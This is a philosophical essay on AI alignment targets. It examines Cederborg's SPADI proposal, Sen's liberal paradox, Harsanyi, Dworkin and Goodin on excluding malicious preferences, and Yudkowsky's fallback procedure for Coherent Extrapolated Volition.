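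Steve's refusal to let Gregg's preference count can itself be a wish about Gregg, because Steve wants the AI to give Gregg less influence. Gregg would certainly not approve. The rule works only if the AI treats approval as a power that each person has, and doesn't filter how they use it as it would filter an ordinary preference.

### Influence over what the AI wants

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* names the property the rule is supposed to provide. A design has Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) if it gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Cederborg doesn't say how much influence is meaningful and admits that some cases are unclear, but one vote among billions is clearly too little.

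He wants to protect Steve when the AI acquires its goals because he thinks later protections are unreliable. A clever AI with a goal that was bad for Steve would look for ways around any restriction. This matters even if Steve isn't selfish, because an AI with the goal of hurting an altruist could do so by hurting the people he cares about.

This is a good argument for getting the AI's goals right, but personal influence may not be the only way to do that. The designers could include in the AI's goal that nobody's life falls below some decent minimum. Steve would have no say over preferences about him, but pushing him below that minimum would conflict with the AI's goal. Cederborg could reply that the designers might define the minimum badly and leave Steve no way to object. Requiring Steve's approval protects him better against their mistakes, but this doesn't show that every safe design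 must have SPADI.

Cederborg claims that SPADI is necessary for basic safety but "far from sufficient". An AI could ignore every hostile wish about Steve and still ruin his life as a side effect of something else. It could also misread what he would approve of.

### Dave's knuckles and the will of the group

Cederborg's larger claim is that no Group AI, meaning an AI that can be described as doing what a group wants, can have SPADI. He argues for it with a restricted version of the knuckle-cracking case.

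In one thought experiment, an AI gets its goal entirely from billions of people, including Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else wants to rid him of that liking. The AI can do this without side effects, and nobody would think it violated his rights. This is the only thing people disagree about, and they agree that everyone feels equally strongly about it. They also agree that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle cracking. Nobody has any wish about individual autonomy, or about whether the group should get its way.

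Cederborg reasons as follows:

1. Any AI that does what this group wants will change Dave.
2. Any AI with SPADI will leave him alone, because changing him would mean adopting a preference about him over which he had no influence.
3. No AI can do both, so no Group AI has SPADI.

Dave would otherwise have very little influence in the parliament. Suppose the others value changing him at 1 and leaving him alone at 0, while Dave's values are the reverse. With n people, the others expect (n − 1)/n without a deal, and Dave expects 1/n. A lottery that changes Dave with probability p gives the others p and Dave 1 − p, so both sides accept it only if p is exactly (n − 1)/n. With eight billion people, Dave would have a one in eight billion chance of being left alone, and he would not get even that chance under the real rule, which is that the proposal with the most votes wins.

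The second step assumes that meaningful influence gives Dave a veto. A weaker reading of SPADI could count Dave's objection a thousand times as much as anyone else's wish about him. That is a lot of influence, but he would still lose to eight billion people. The AI is guaranteed to leave him alone only if his objection works as a veto, as it does under the concern-or-approval rule when nobody is acting out of concern.

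The first step is harder to defend, partly because Cederborg himself holds that a group has no will until somebody chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes. One such rule would ignore any preference about Dave that Dave doesn't approve of, and under it the group's will would be to leave him alone. If the group has no will apart from such rules, it isn't obvious why this rule would misrepresent what the group wants.

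Cederborg can answer that, under his restrictions, everyone in the example, including Dave, agrees on what the group wants, and nobody cares about autonomy. Saying that an AI does what this group wants when it leaves Dave alone would stretch the meaning of the words.

That answer works for the people in the example, but real people care about autonomy. Many want to protect individuals even from majorities they themselves belong to. If nearly everyone would choose the concern-or-approval rule on reflection, an AI that followed it would be doing what they want in the ordinary sense. CEV was meant to be a starting procedure that people could replace in this way. Cederborg's argument shows that such a procedure could fail to protect Dave, depending on what people turn out to want, but it provides much less evidence about how likely real people are to abandon him.

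The example also doesn't show that a Group AI would be dangerous, since Dave only loses a habit. Cederborg bases the claim of danger on the hostile wishes in a real population and on an analogy with cells. If Gregg wants to exist as a computer upload and doesn't want his body to survive, an AI that does what he wants will kill all his cells. Nobody would conclude that the AI had misunderstood Gregg. Cederborg thinks it should be no more surprising if doing what a group wants is bad for its members.

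The analogy explains why an AI could serve a group correctly and still harm individuals in it. But Gregg's wishes are not a combination of his cells' wishes, whereas a group's decision depends on what its members want, and nearly all of them want to avoid being hurt. How well the decision protects them depends on the rule for combining their wishes. The random-dictator baseline may protect them very badly, but that would be a result of the particular rule and does not follow from the difference between groups and individuals.

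### Prude, Lewd and one book

In his last reply to Randall, Cederborg suggested looking at a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen and at the idea of "nosy preferences", which are preferences about other people's private affairs. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls in your own home, it should not matter that most people would prefer white.

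Sen proves that the conflict goes deeper than majority rule. He considers rules that turn individual rankings into a social preference that never goes round in a circle, so that there is always a best option. University of Amsterdam slides with the same title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), set out his three conditions formally. In words, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every logically possible set of individual rankings.
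- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- **Liberalism.** For each person there is at least one pair of options between which that person's own preference decides society's preference.

No rule meets all three conditions when there are at least two people. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
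|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage that explains these rankings. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude more. Prude would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, because he thinks it would be more dangerous for Lewd to read it.

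Liberalism lets Prude decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, so society prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it. It lets Lewd make the same choice for himself, so society prefers Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) points out that a planner who considered only these two preferences would give the book to Lewd. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto condition makes society prefer that too. Society's preferences therefore form a circle, since it prefers Prude reading to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading. An Econlib article describes the same circle.

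The proof also works if the two people's private choices have no option in common. Suppose Ann decides between x and y, and Ben decides between z and w. Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Ann chooses x over y, and Ben chooses z over w. Both of them prefer w to x and y to z. Society therefore prefers x to y, y to z, z to w and w to x.

Cederborg's rule avoids the circle by ignoring nosy preferences. Suppose neither man's wish about the other expresses concern, and neither man approves of the other's wish. Prude's delegate then cares only that Prude doesn't have to read the book, and Lewd's delegate cares only that Lewd can. The AI gives the book to Lewd, although both men, by their full preferences, would rather it went to Prude. The rule therefore protects private choices, but, as Sen's theorem leads one to expect, the AI may reject something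 everybody prefers.

Approval could remove that drawback. If both men know that Lewd will otherwise get the book, each has a reason to let the other's nosy preference count, and Prude would then read it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a similar reply to Sen in 1974, allowing people to waive their rights. But Prude would approve only to keep the book away from Lewd, so his nosy preference would affect the decision through his approval even if the AI refused to count it directly. The designers would have to decide whether to accept approval given for such a reason.

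Sen's theorem does not prove Cederborg's claim about Group AIs. The Pareto condition applies only when everyone agrees, and Dave disagrees with everyone else. Sen's liberalism is also stronger than SPADI in one respect, because it lets a person settle society's preference between two outcomes. SPADI only gives her influence over the preferences the AI adopts, and she could still lose the outcome she wanted because of somebody else's unrelated project.

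In another respect, Sen's result is harder to reject than Cederborg's argument. A critic can reject Cederborg's argument by denying that a group's will must follow an overwhelming majority. In its place, Sen needs only the assumption that society should follow a unanimous preference.

Restating people's rights in terms of how they see their own situation may not help. According to an article on the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently, and proved that individual rights can still clash with the Pareto condition. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would soften the conflict. An AI that consulted billions of people would find many such differences. For example, Dave may describe his knuckle cracking as a private habit while his neighbours describe it as a noise in their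 street.

### Whom a preference is about

Cederborg's rule depends on dividing preferences by the people they concern, and the formula with gᵢ and hᵢⱼ assumes this is easy. Suppose Carol wants Ann and Ben to stay married. Ann is happy for this wish to count, but Ben wants a divorce. The AI can't count only the part of Carol's wish that concerns Ann, because a marriage needs both of them.

If the AI needs approval from everyone a preference concerns, Ben can cancel Carol's wish about him. But any one person could also cancel someone else's wish for greater equality among all people, because that wish concerns everyone. This is less drastic than a veto under the Pareto test, since the AI can still act on other wishes, but it would exclude many political ideals from the bargaining.

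In the comments under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg suggests a narrower version for a parliament that keeps the Pareto test. Each person would have a say over demands that refer only to them, so Bob's demand that the AI punish Dave would need Dave's approval. Cederborg prefers this to making Bob kinder through extrapolation. Under a literal reading, Bob could avoid the rule by demanding that the AI punish Dave and Steve together. The designers would have to split such a demand into one about each man, but they couldn't split a demand about a marriage this way.

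Children raise a different difficulty. A mother's wish to have her three-year-old vaccinated counts because it expresses concern, even if the child screams. Her wish to bring him up in a strict religion may express equal concern, but people outside the religion may think it will harm him. The AI could ask what the child would approve of as an adult. But he may approve of the religious upbringing if she gives it to him, and be glad to have escaped it if she doesn't.

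Cederborg's rule gives a say to each person in the group the AI consults, which leaves out people who do not yet exist. The man who wants exact re-enactments of a famine could ask the AI to create new people for them, and no existing person would have a say over how those people were treated. Anyone who cared about the new people would still fear his vote, so he would keep his bargaining power. If the designers extended the rule to future people, the AI might satisfy it by creating people who approved of starving. The designers would then have to forbid creating such people too, or judge the man's wish by what people with ordinary human desires would accept.

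The condition about concern does not fully protect even adults, because a wish that meets it counts without Steve's approval. Someone may sincerely believe that painful penance would save Steve's soul. Better information might correct that belief, but it might not sway someone who simply values a life of discipline and suffering above a comfortable one. Suppose 1 per cent of people wanted to impose such a life on everyone else for their own good, and the others thought it 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected value without a deal would again be −0.01.

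Whether such a wish counts depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses. The wish for penance expresses concern by the believer's standard but not by Steve's. If the AI uses Steve's standard, however, the condition about concern allows little that he would not have approved of anyway. If it uses the designers' standard, Steve depends on their judgement. The condition would let the AI change even Dave if the others want him to stop cracking his knuckles because they believe he would be happier. The rule as Cederborg states it therefore doesn't always provide the influence that SPADI requires.

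The designers could drop that condition and require approval in every case. The AI would then ignore a friend's wish to save a man who is temporarily depressed and wants to die, unless it judged that he would approve after recovering. Cederborg's original version handles this case better, but only because it permits some interference that people reject.

Many wishes affect Steve without mentioning him. For example, someone who likes lakes may want to flood the valley where Steve lives. If that wish counts as being about Steve, he has a say over it, and so does everyone else who would notice the change. If it doesn't, an AI could destroy his home without adopting any preference about him. It is also unclear whether Bob's wish not to live under an unethical AI is about Dave, since it mentions only the AI but requires Dave to be punished.

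One possible test is to change what happens to Steve, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the other person's utility changes. The lake lover passes if he is just as happy whether Steve moves away contented or in despair. Bob fails because his opinion of the AI depends on what happens to Dave. But someone who wants to maximize the world's happiness also fails, since Steve's happiness is part of the total. The AI would have to treat that wish as concern for Steve, and might also have to ask Steve about someone else's wish for equality if it would make him poorer.

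The test would also not protect Steve if the lake lover's plan drowned him as a side effect. A rule based on effects would protect him, but nearly every large project affects somebody who dislikes it. The AI would then need a separate rule to decide which effects give people a say, such as a list of harms or a system of property rights.

### Whose values the rule imposes

Randall thought his search for a way to exclude utility inverters had, compared with SPADI, brought him to "a similar place by another route". Cederborg disagreed, and the two proposals do treat Dave differently. Randall would let other people's preference about Dave's knuckles count, while under SPADI that preference can't prevail over Dave's objection.

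Another commenter in the same thread objected more generally that any AI that combines the values of thousands of people has to settle their disagreements, and that choosing how to settle them requires value judgements. The commenter concluded that "the nominal society is just a society of you", because the designer aligns the AI with what he thinks is good.

Cederborg replied that he was criticising genuine proposals to do what humanity wants, not proposals to do what one person wants under a misleading name. He suggested telling them apart by how a designer responds to the objection that an AI would be bad for individuals. If the designer answers that such an AI would, by definition, not have been built correctly, Cederborg thinks the designer probably believes in a group will that exists before anyone defines it. His reason is that nobody would defend an AI that obeys one man by claiming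 that it could never hurt anyone else. This clarifies which proposals Cederborg has in mind, but it doesn't answer the criticism he was replying to as it applies to his own rule.

He comes closer to an answer in his post. He accepts that requiring SPADI goes against the will of many groups one could define, but so does every other choice, including building no AI. He would rather protect individuals, because they exist and can object no matter which rule the designers choose. That is a reason to care what happens to them, but it doesn't show that each person should have special authority over preferences about herself. A designer who cared equally about every individual might instead add up their well-being and base decisions on the total.

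The commenter's conclusion still goes too far. A designer who chooses the concern-or-approval rule lets people decide what they want for themselves and what to do with most of the universe, and the result may be a world he dislikes. But he does settle one moral question for everyone before the bargaining starts. If someone believes that a whole community is responsible for each member's conduct, the AI would ignore many of her wishes about her neighbours, even those without malice.

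## Whether leaving malicious preferences out is justified

Even if the AI could recognise malice perfectly, its designers would still need a reason to ignore something that a person wants after full reflection. Economists and philosophers faced this problem long before anyone proposed CEV, because a utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences has to decide what to do about people who prefer that others suffer.

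### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, leaves malicious preferences out of the sum in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that what is good or bad for someone ultimately depends only on that person's own wants. He allows for mistakes by using people's "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for making choices. This is close to what CEV calls extrapolation.

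Harsanyi accepts that malice may survive this correction, so he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice in a separate step. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. Our moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy.
2. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of sheer ill will.
3. His wish to hurt the other person therefore has no claim on us, and the sum should leave it out.

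Harsanyi adds that someone with such wishes still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Randall's filtered delegates fit this description well, because Gregg keeps his vote but his delegate doesn't share his hatred of Dave.

The exclusion seems to contradict preference autonomy, since Gregg's own wants include Dave's suffering. Harsanyi could answer that autonomy settles only what is good for Gregg. Gregg's life might go better by his own standards if Dave suffered, but other people wouldn't owe him help in bringing that about. Harsanyi's sum would then measure how far people get what they have a moral claim to, rather than how well their lives go, and preferences alone can't determine what people have a moral claim to. Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams conclude that the exclusion rests on a simple moral judgement, which no formal condition on preferences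 can capture.

They also raise the mathematical problem that a person's utilities may not determine what he would want without his malice. Harsanyi measures utilities by a person's choices between gambles, and those choices reflect all his motives together. Suppose a man values a feast at 10 if his rival goes hungry and at 2 if the rival feasts too, and values a bowl of stew at 5 either way. His choices don't show whether he would prefer the feast or the stew without his spite. The feast may be worth 10 to him, with envy taking away 8 when his rival feasts, or it may be worth 2, with the rival's hunger adding 8. The AI could work out what he would want if he had never felt any spite, but it would then be consulting a somewhat different man.

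Harsanyi also lacks a general test for what counts as antisocial. Sen and Williams assume he doesn't mean every wish whose satisfaction frustrates someone else's wish, since that would rule out ordinary competition. He might mean wishes directed against other people's wishes, but this would include his own objection to envy. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate interests from illegitimate ones but gave no clear formal criterion. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but leaves it for another occasion.

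Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that the theory is internally inconsistent even apart from its treatment of malice, because Harsanyi sets aside choices people make rashly or in excitement. This objection is weaker against CEV, which never claimed to take people's choices as they are. But CEV departs from those choices only in ways the person would on reflection, so it doesn't justify removing malice that survives reflection.

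### Counting malice for less

A utilitarian could also count malicious preferences and rely on the victims' losses to outweigh them. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart for the view that malicious preferences should not be excluded. Counting them works well when few people are malicious. But if Dave would lose 1,000 units of utility and each spectator would gain 1 from watching him suffer, the gains of 1,001 spectators would be enough to justify hurting him. Harsanyi's exclusion protects Dave however many spectators there are.

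One compromise would be to give malice less weight. If it counted for a hundredth of its normal weight, it would take 100,001 spectators to outweigh Dave's loss. But in CEV's parliament, reducing the weight would achieve very little, because people like George have almost as much power with a weak wish as with a strong one. Designers who use the parliament therefore have a reason to exclude malice completely that a utilitarian who adds up utilities doesn't have.

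Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill only partly supports excluding malicious preferences. CEV is meant partly to help people, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he would decline to help with certain things even if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on them, and he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too. But he also included everyone in order to be fair and to avoid a fight over the AI. Gregg, who wants to hurt Dave, can therefore say that he was relying on an equal vote, not on anyone's goodwill. Harsanyi gives a good reason for nobody to help Gregg hurt Dave, but not yet a reason why the designers, rather than humanity as a whole, should decide which of Gregg's wishes count.

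### Dworkin's charge of double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for excluding malicious preferences that doesn't depend on goodwill. According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that equal consideration and respect require us to count only the personal ones. My wish to be rich and yours should both count, but if my wish that you be poor counts too, somebody's interests have been counted twice.

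Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last flat in a building. Carl already has a flat, but he wants Ben to get this one because he despises Ann's religion. If everyone's wishes count, Ben wins two to one. On Dworkin's view, Ben's wish has then been counted twice, and Ann has lost because of Carl's contempt for her.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that counting Carl's wish isn't double counting. Carl is a third person, and the sum counts his wish once, like everybody else's. Leaving it out would mean not counting him at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, so if something is wrong with Carl's wish, it must be what he wants. In a 1981 essay, Dworkin gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on arithmetic. He argued that a rule that treats everyone's wishes as equally important contradicts itself if it gives weight to the view that some people's wishes matter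 less.

That version works against Carl if he thinks Ann matters less than Ben. It works less well against Gregg, who might accept that Dave's wishes are as important as his own and still want Dave to suffer because he hates him.

The original distinction also excludes benevolent preferences. A mother's wish for her son to have a good life is about what another person gets, so it is as external as Carl's. The economist Ng, responding to Harsanyi, accepts this consequence and argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious, except where that concern affects their own welfare. The son's welfare is already part of the total, so he loses nothing he was owed when his mother's wish is left out.

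Excluding both kind and cruel wishes would appeal to the designers of CEV because they would not have to decide that kindness is better than cruelty. But Ng's reasoning depends on counting everyone who matters, whereas CEV consults only living humans. Animals would lose their only protection in the parliament if the activists' wish that farmers stop farming didn't count.

According to the dictionary, critics also doubt that anyone can find a clear line between personal and external preferences. A man's wish to worship in a church without heretics is about both the kind of church he gets and where heretics may go. Sen and Williams raise a further objection for utilitarians, that giving personal preferences more importance than external ones means giving up welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how far people's wants are satisfied. CEV's designers need not be welfarists,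 so they can accept this, but then they can't defend the exclusion as simply giving people what they want.

### Goodin's laundered preferences

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin calls removing objectionable wishes "laundering preferences". He distinguishes filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out, such as rights. Randall's variant filters what goes in, while a rule that nobody may use his share of the universe to torture others would filter what comes out.

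Goodin defends the exclusion partly by arguing that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. A man may privately want his neighbour to be poor, but in a public debate he has to offer reasons that other people could accept. Excluding his private wish holds him to a standard he already observes in public. CEV's clause about growing up further together relies on a similar effect.

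But public argument may only teach people to hide what they want, as Fred hid his hatred of Steve behind a respectable reason. Extrapolation would probably deal with Fred, but Bob is harder because he believes heretics deserve punishment, would say so to anyone, and thinks everybody ought to agree. Goodin's argument gives no reason to exclude a wish that its holder openly defends.

A filter on results may be easier to justify to someone like Bob. It forbids everyone, whatever their motives, from hurting Dave, and it doesn't treat part of Bob's mind as unfit to be represented. The designers still have to decide what counts as harm. If such a rule protected people just as effectively as removing malice from the delegates, the case for judging motives would be much weaker.

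### The "selfish bastards" problem

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed his own exclusion for a hypothetical world in which 90 per cent of people remain "selfish bastards" after extrapolation. This majority would be willing to hurt artificial people, and would gain so much from ruling over them that the other 10 per cent could not stop them in a parliament.

Yudkowsky asks why the people who funded and built the AI should hand the future over to this majority. Fairness to everyone isn't a sufficient reason, because handing it over would be unfair to the artificial people. Refusing would not betray the builders' supporters, since by assumption the majority neither supported the project nor had to permit it. Handing the future over would not be deferring to a wiser judge either, because even the builders' own extrapolated wishes would condemn the result.

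He wants to avoid both this outcome and a takeover by the builders, so he suggests the following procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out their CEV. If anyone's extrapolated self worries that somebody will check the result, the AI deletes that worry, so that the check can't influence what people want.
2. The AI works out a second CEV for the contributors alone and weights each of them by contribution. This CEV can accept or reject the first one but can't correct it.
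3. If the contributors' CEV accepts, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.
4. If it rejects, the AI computes a fallback CEV. It starts again with all living people but leaves out the parts of them that would disregard others if they held unchecked power.
5. The contributors' CEV votes on the fallback. If it accepts, the AI carries that out. If it rejects, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

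In both votes, the AI removes strategic considerations. The contributors' CEV has to judge whether the result of everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow, and must not reject that result merely because it would like the fallback better. The judges are the contributors as they would be on reflection, so the real contributors need not see the result and be tempted to change it.

Under this procedure, the contributors can get only everyone's CEV, the fallback or nothing. A free choice among these three outcomes carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Yudkowsky used the same figure in 2004, when he thought that programmers whose first plan failed should have about three tries. But bits measure only how many options someone has, and the choice between two of these could decide whether most of what humanity wants counts at all.

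Yudkowsky designed the procedure for a cruel majority, but it might also work against the few fanatics in Cederborg's argument. If the fanatics obtained a terrible concession from everyone else, the contributors' CEV could reject the result, and the fallback would remove the parts of Gregg that would torment heretics if he had the power. Whether this works depends on how the contributors' wishes are combined into one vote, which Yudkowsky doesn't explain. If their delegates bargained from a random-dictator baseline, a fanatic among the contributors might have too much influence too.

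### Whether the people excluded can complain

The fallback is supposed to have a kind of poetic justice. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who isn't a contributor, demanding that they include the part of her that would act against them if it could. If it is acceptable to act unilaterally, he asks, why can't the contributors unilaterally remove that part? Alice seems to face a dilemma:

- If she thinks that powerful people may disregard others, she can't object when the contributors disregard her.
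- If she thinks they may not, she should not want to disregard others herself, and the fallback would then have nothing to remove.

The second half assumes that she would act on her principles. Someone might sincerely believe that rulers should care about their subjects but know that she would become a tyrant if she ruled. She could object to the exclusion without contradicting herself. Extrapolation may leave few such people, since it is meant to give people more self-control.

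Even if Alice can't coherently object to the exclusion, other people can. Carol may respect every person's wishes and think that even tyrants deserve a full vote. The fallback keeps all of Carol's wishes, and she can object on Alice's behalf. Yudkowsky claims only that Alice has no coherent grounds for a rebuke, which doesn't show that the exclusion is right.

Excluding Bob's preference for punishing heretics is harder to justify. Suppose he would insist on the same punishment for himself if he became a heretic. With unchecked power he would punish heretics regardless of what they wanted, so the fallback would presumably remove at least that preference. But he believes that heresy deserves punishment, whoever commits it and whoever is in charge, not that power gives anyone permission to disregard others. He can therefore object that the contributors are wronging him, and his own principles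 don't commit him to accepting the exclusion.

The contributors might reply that Bob overrides heretics because he thinks they are wrong, so they may override him for the same reason. Bob would answer that only people who are right may do this, and that he is right and they are not. The contributors could say the same to him. Neither side can refute the other from a principle they share, and the contributors get their way because they built the AI. To justify excluding Bob's wish, they need to defend a moral claim directly, such as that nobody should suffer as Dave would for their beliefs. Many people would accept that claim, but it doesn't follow from Bob's own principle.

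A more patient Bob might escape the filter. If he ruled the world, he might extrapolate everyone, give each person a vote and argue for punishment within that procedure. Because he would not be acting unilaterally, his wish would remain in the fallback and give him bargaining power under a random-dictator baseline. Yudkowsky's detailed wording could also miss a sadist, since it removes only people who would neither extrapolate other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. A sadist could extrapolate his victims to learn what they wanted and deny it to them. The shorter summary, which speaks of acting without any concern for others, would exclude him.

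### The conflict with CEV's neutrality

In 2004 Yudkowsky argued against much of the case for leaving malicious preferences out. He considered extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, and asked how anyone had decided that compassion was good and hatred bad. A human mind made that judgement, so he wanted CEV to extrapolate the judgement instead of having programmers write the conclusion into it.

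Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He argued that an AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who believe it is, and that if most people don't believe it after reflection, programmers who insist on the right are imposing their own view. He thought he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten rights, and he expected humanity's CEV to adopt its own bill of rights. He also disliked the idea of weighting people by kindness, and said that programmers who defined kindness would be taking over the world by proxy. He wrote that anyone who adjusts CEV to make sure it comes out right may as well abandon it.

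The fallback is less of a reversal than it seems, because it applies only if the neutral version produces something intolerable. Even in 2004, Yudkowsky allowed for other attempts if CEV failed, such as extrapolating an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Randall's filter would operate from the start, whether or not it was needed. Designers who use the filter must therefore be confident that they already know which wishes should not count, while those who use the fallback need only be confident in judging an outcome that has already gone wrong.

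One way to test an exclusion is Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which careful al-Qaeda programmers and an atheist American Jew each look for advice the other could accept. "Leave out wicked preferences" fails because each would leave out much of what the other wants. "Leave out the wish that someone suffer for its own sake" does better because the al-Qaeda programmers, who see themselves as servants of God and not as sadists, might accept it. But they might accept it precisely because it doesn't remove their wish to punish unbelievers. If it did, they would have the same reason to fight as before. A filter therefore tends to become harder for both sides to accept as it protects more of the people they want to punish.

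People who believe in deserved punishment would be in a similar position. Like the two physicists, they are asked to accept CEV's procedure before they know its result. But if the AI ignores their belief however well it survives reflection, they know in advance that they will lose on this question. It is as if the physicists' AI weighed evidence properly but was forbidden to consider one of the two masses. A retributivist may be mistaken about justice, but she can reasonably say that the designers prevented the procedure from testing her belief.

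This drawback has to be weighed against other people's reasons to refuse. A heretic who might be tortured has a stronger complaint than a retributivist whose belief doesn't count. So if the only alternative were the unfiltered parliament, excluding malice would probably give people less to fight about. The retributivist's complaint is stronger if another bargaining rule could protect heretics without taking sides on whether anyone deserves to suffer.

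### Where the exclusions would stop

Sen and Williams argue that Harsanyi's reasons for excluding antisocial wishes seem to permit excluding every wish that comes from a non-utilitarian morality, though Harsanyi doesn't go that far. He first corrects factual mistakes, then removes antisocial wishes. He also holds that a person's moral preferences, by definition, give equal weight to everyone's interests. If other moral views are simply confused, and the sum of preferences should not count wishes based on confusion, then it should not count wishes based on those views either.

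Designers of CEV could extend their exclusions in a similar way. After removing Gregg's hatred, they might remove Bob's belief in punishment because it has the same effect on Dave, and then a religious parent's wish for a strict upbringing because it resembles Bob's belief. Political groups would have a reason to encourage further exclusions. For example, farmers could call the activists' anger malicious, and the activists could call farming cruel.

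A fixed rule can help designers resist pressure to exclude more preferences. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences sets a definite limit, but it excludes kindness towards others as well as malice. Yudkowsky's fallback considers only what a person would do with power, and he describes it as the minimum filter needed to remove the parts that oppose the reason for running CEV. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences is easier to expand because he introduces it with "such as" and gives no test for adding to it.

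The usual reply to these worries is that no rule for combining wishes is neutral. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". Someone has to choose whether to include animals and the dead, how far to extrapolate people, and what delegates should expect if they fail to agree. Designers who keep both the random-dictator baseline and every preference are also making a choice, and it leaves the heretics worse off.

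This is a good reply to anyone who thinks designers avoid responsibility by keeping malicious preferences, but it doesn't show that all choices impose equally on people. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers someone who says that every choice of goal is his own, so he might as well make himself emperor of the universe. Yudkowsky answers that this would be acting like a jerk, and that the person should look for the least jerkish option. Designers can give each person one delegate without knowing what anybody wants. To exclude malice, they must examine people's wishes and decide that some don't deserve a hearing, which claims more authority and needs a stronger reason. Preventing a few people from having everyone else tormented may well be a strong enough reason, but it wouldn't justify excluding a wish that threatens nobody, such as a man's wish that a rival he will never meet should lose at chess.
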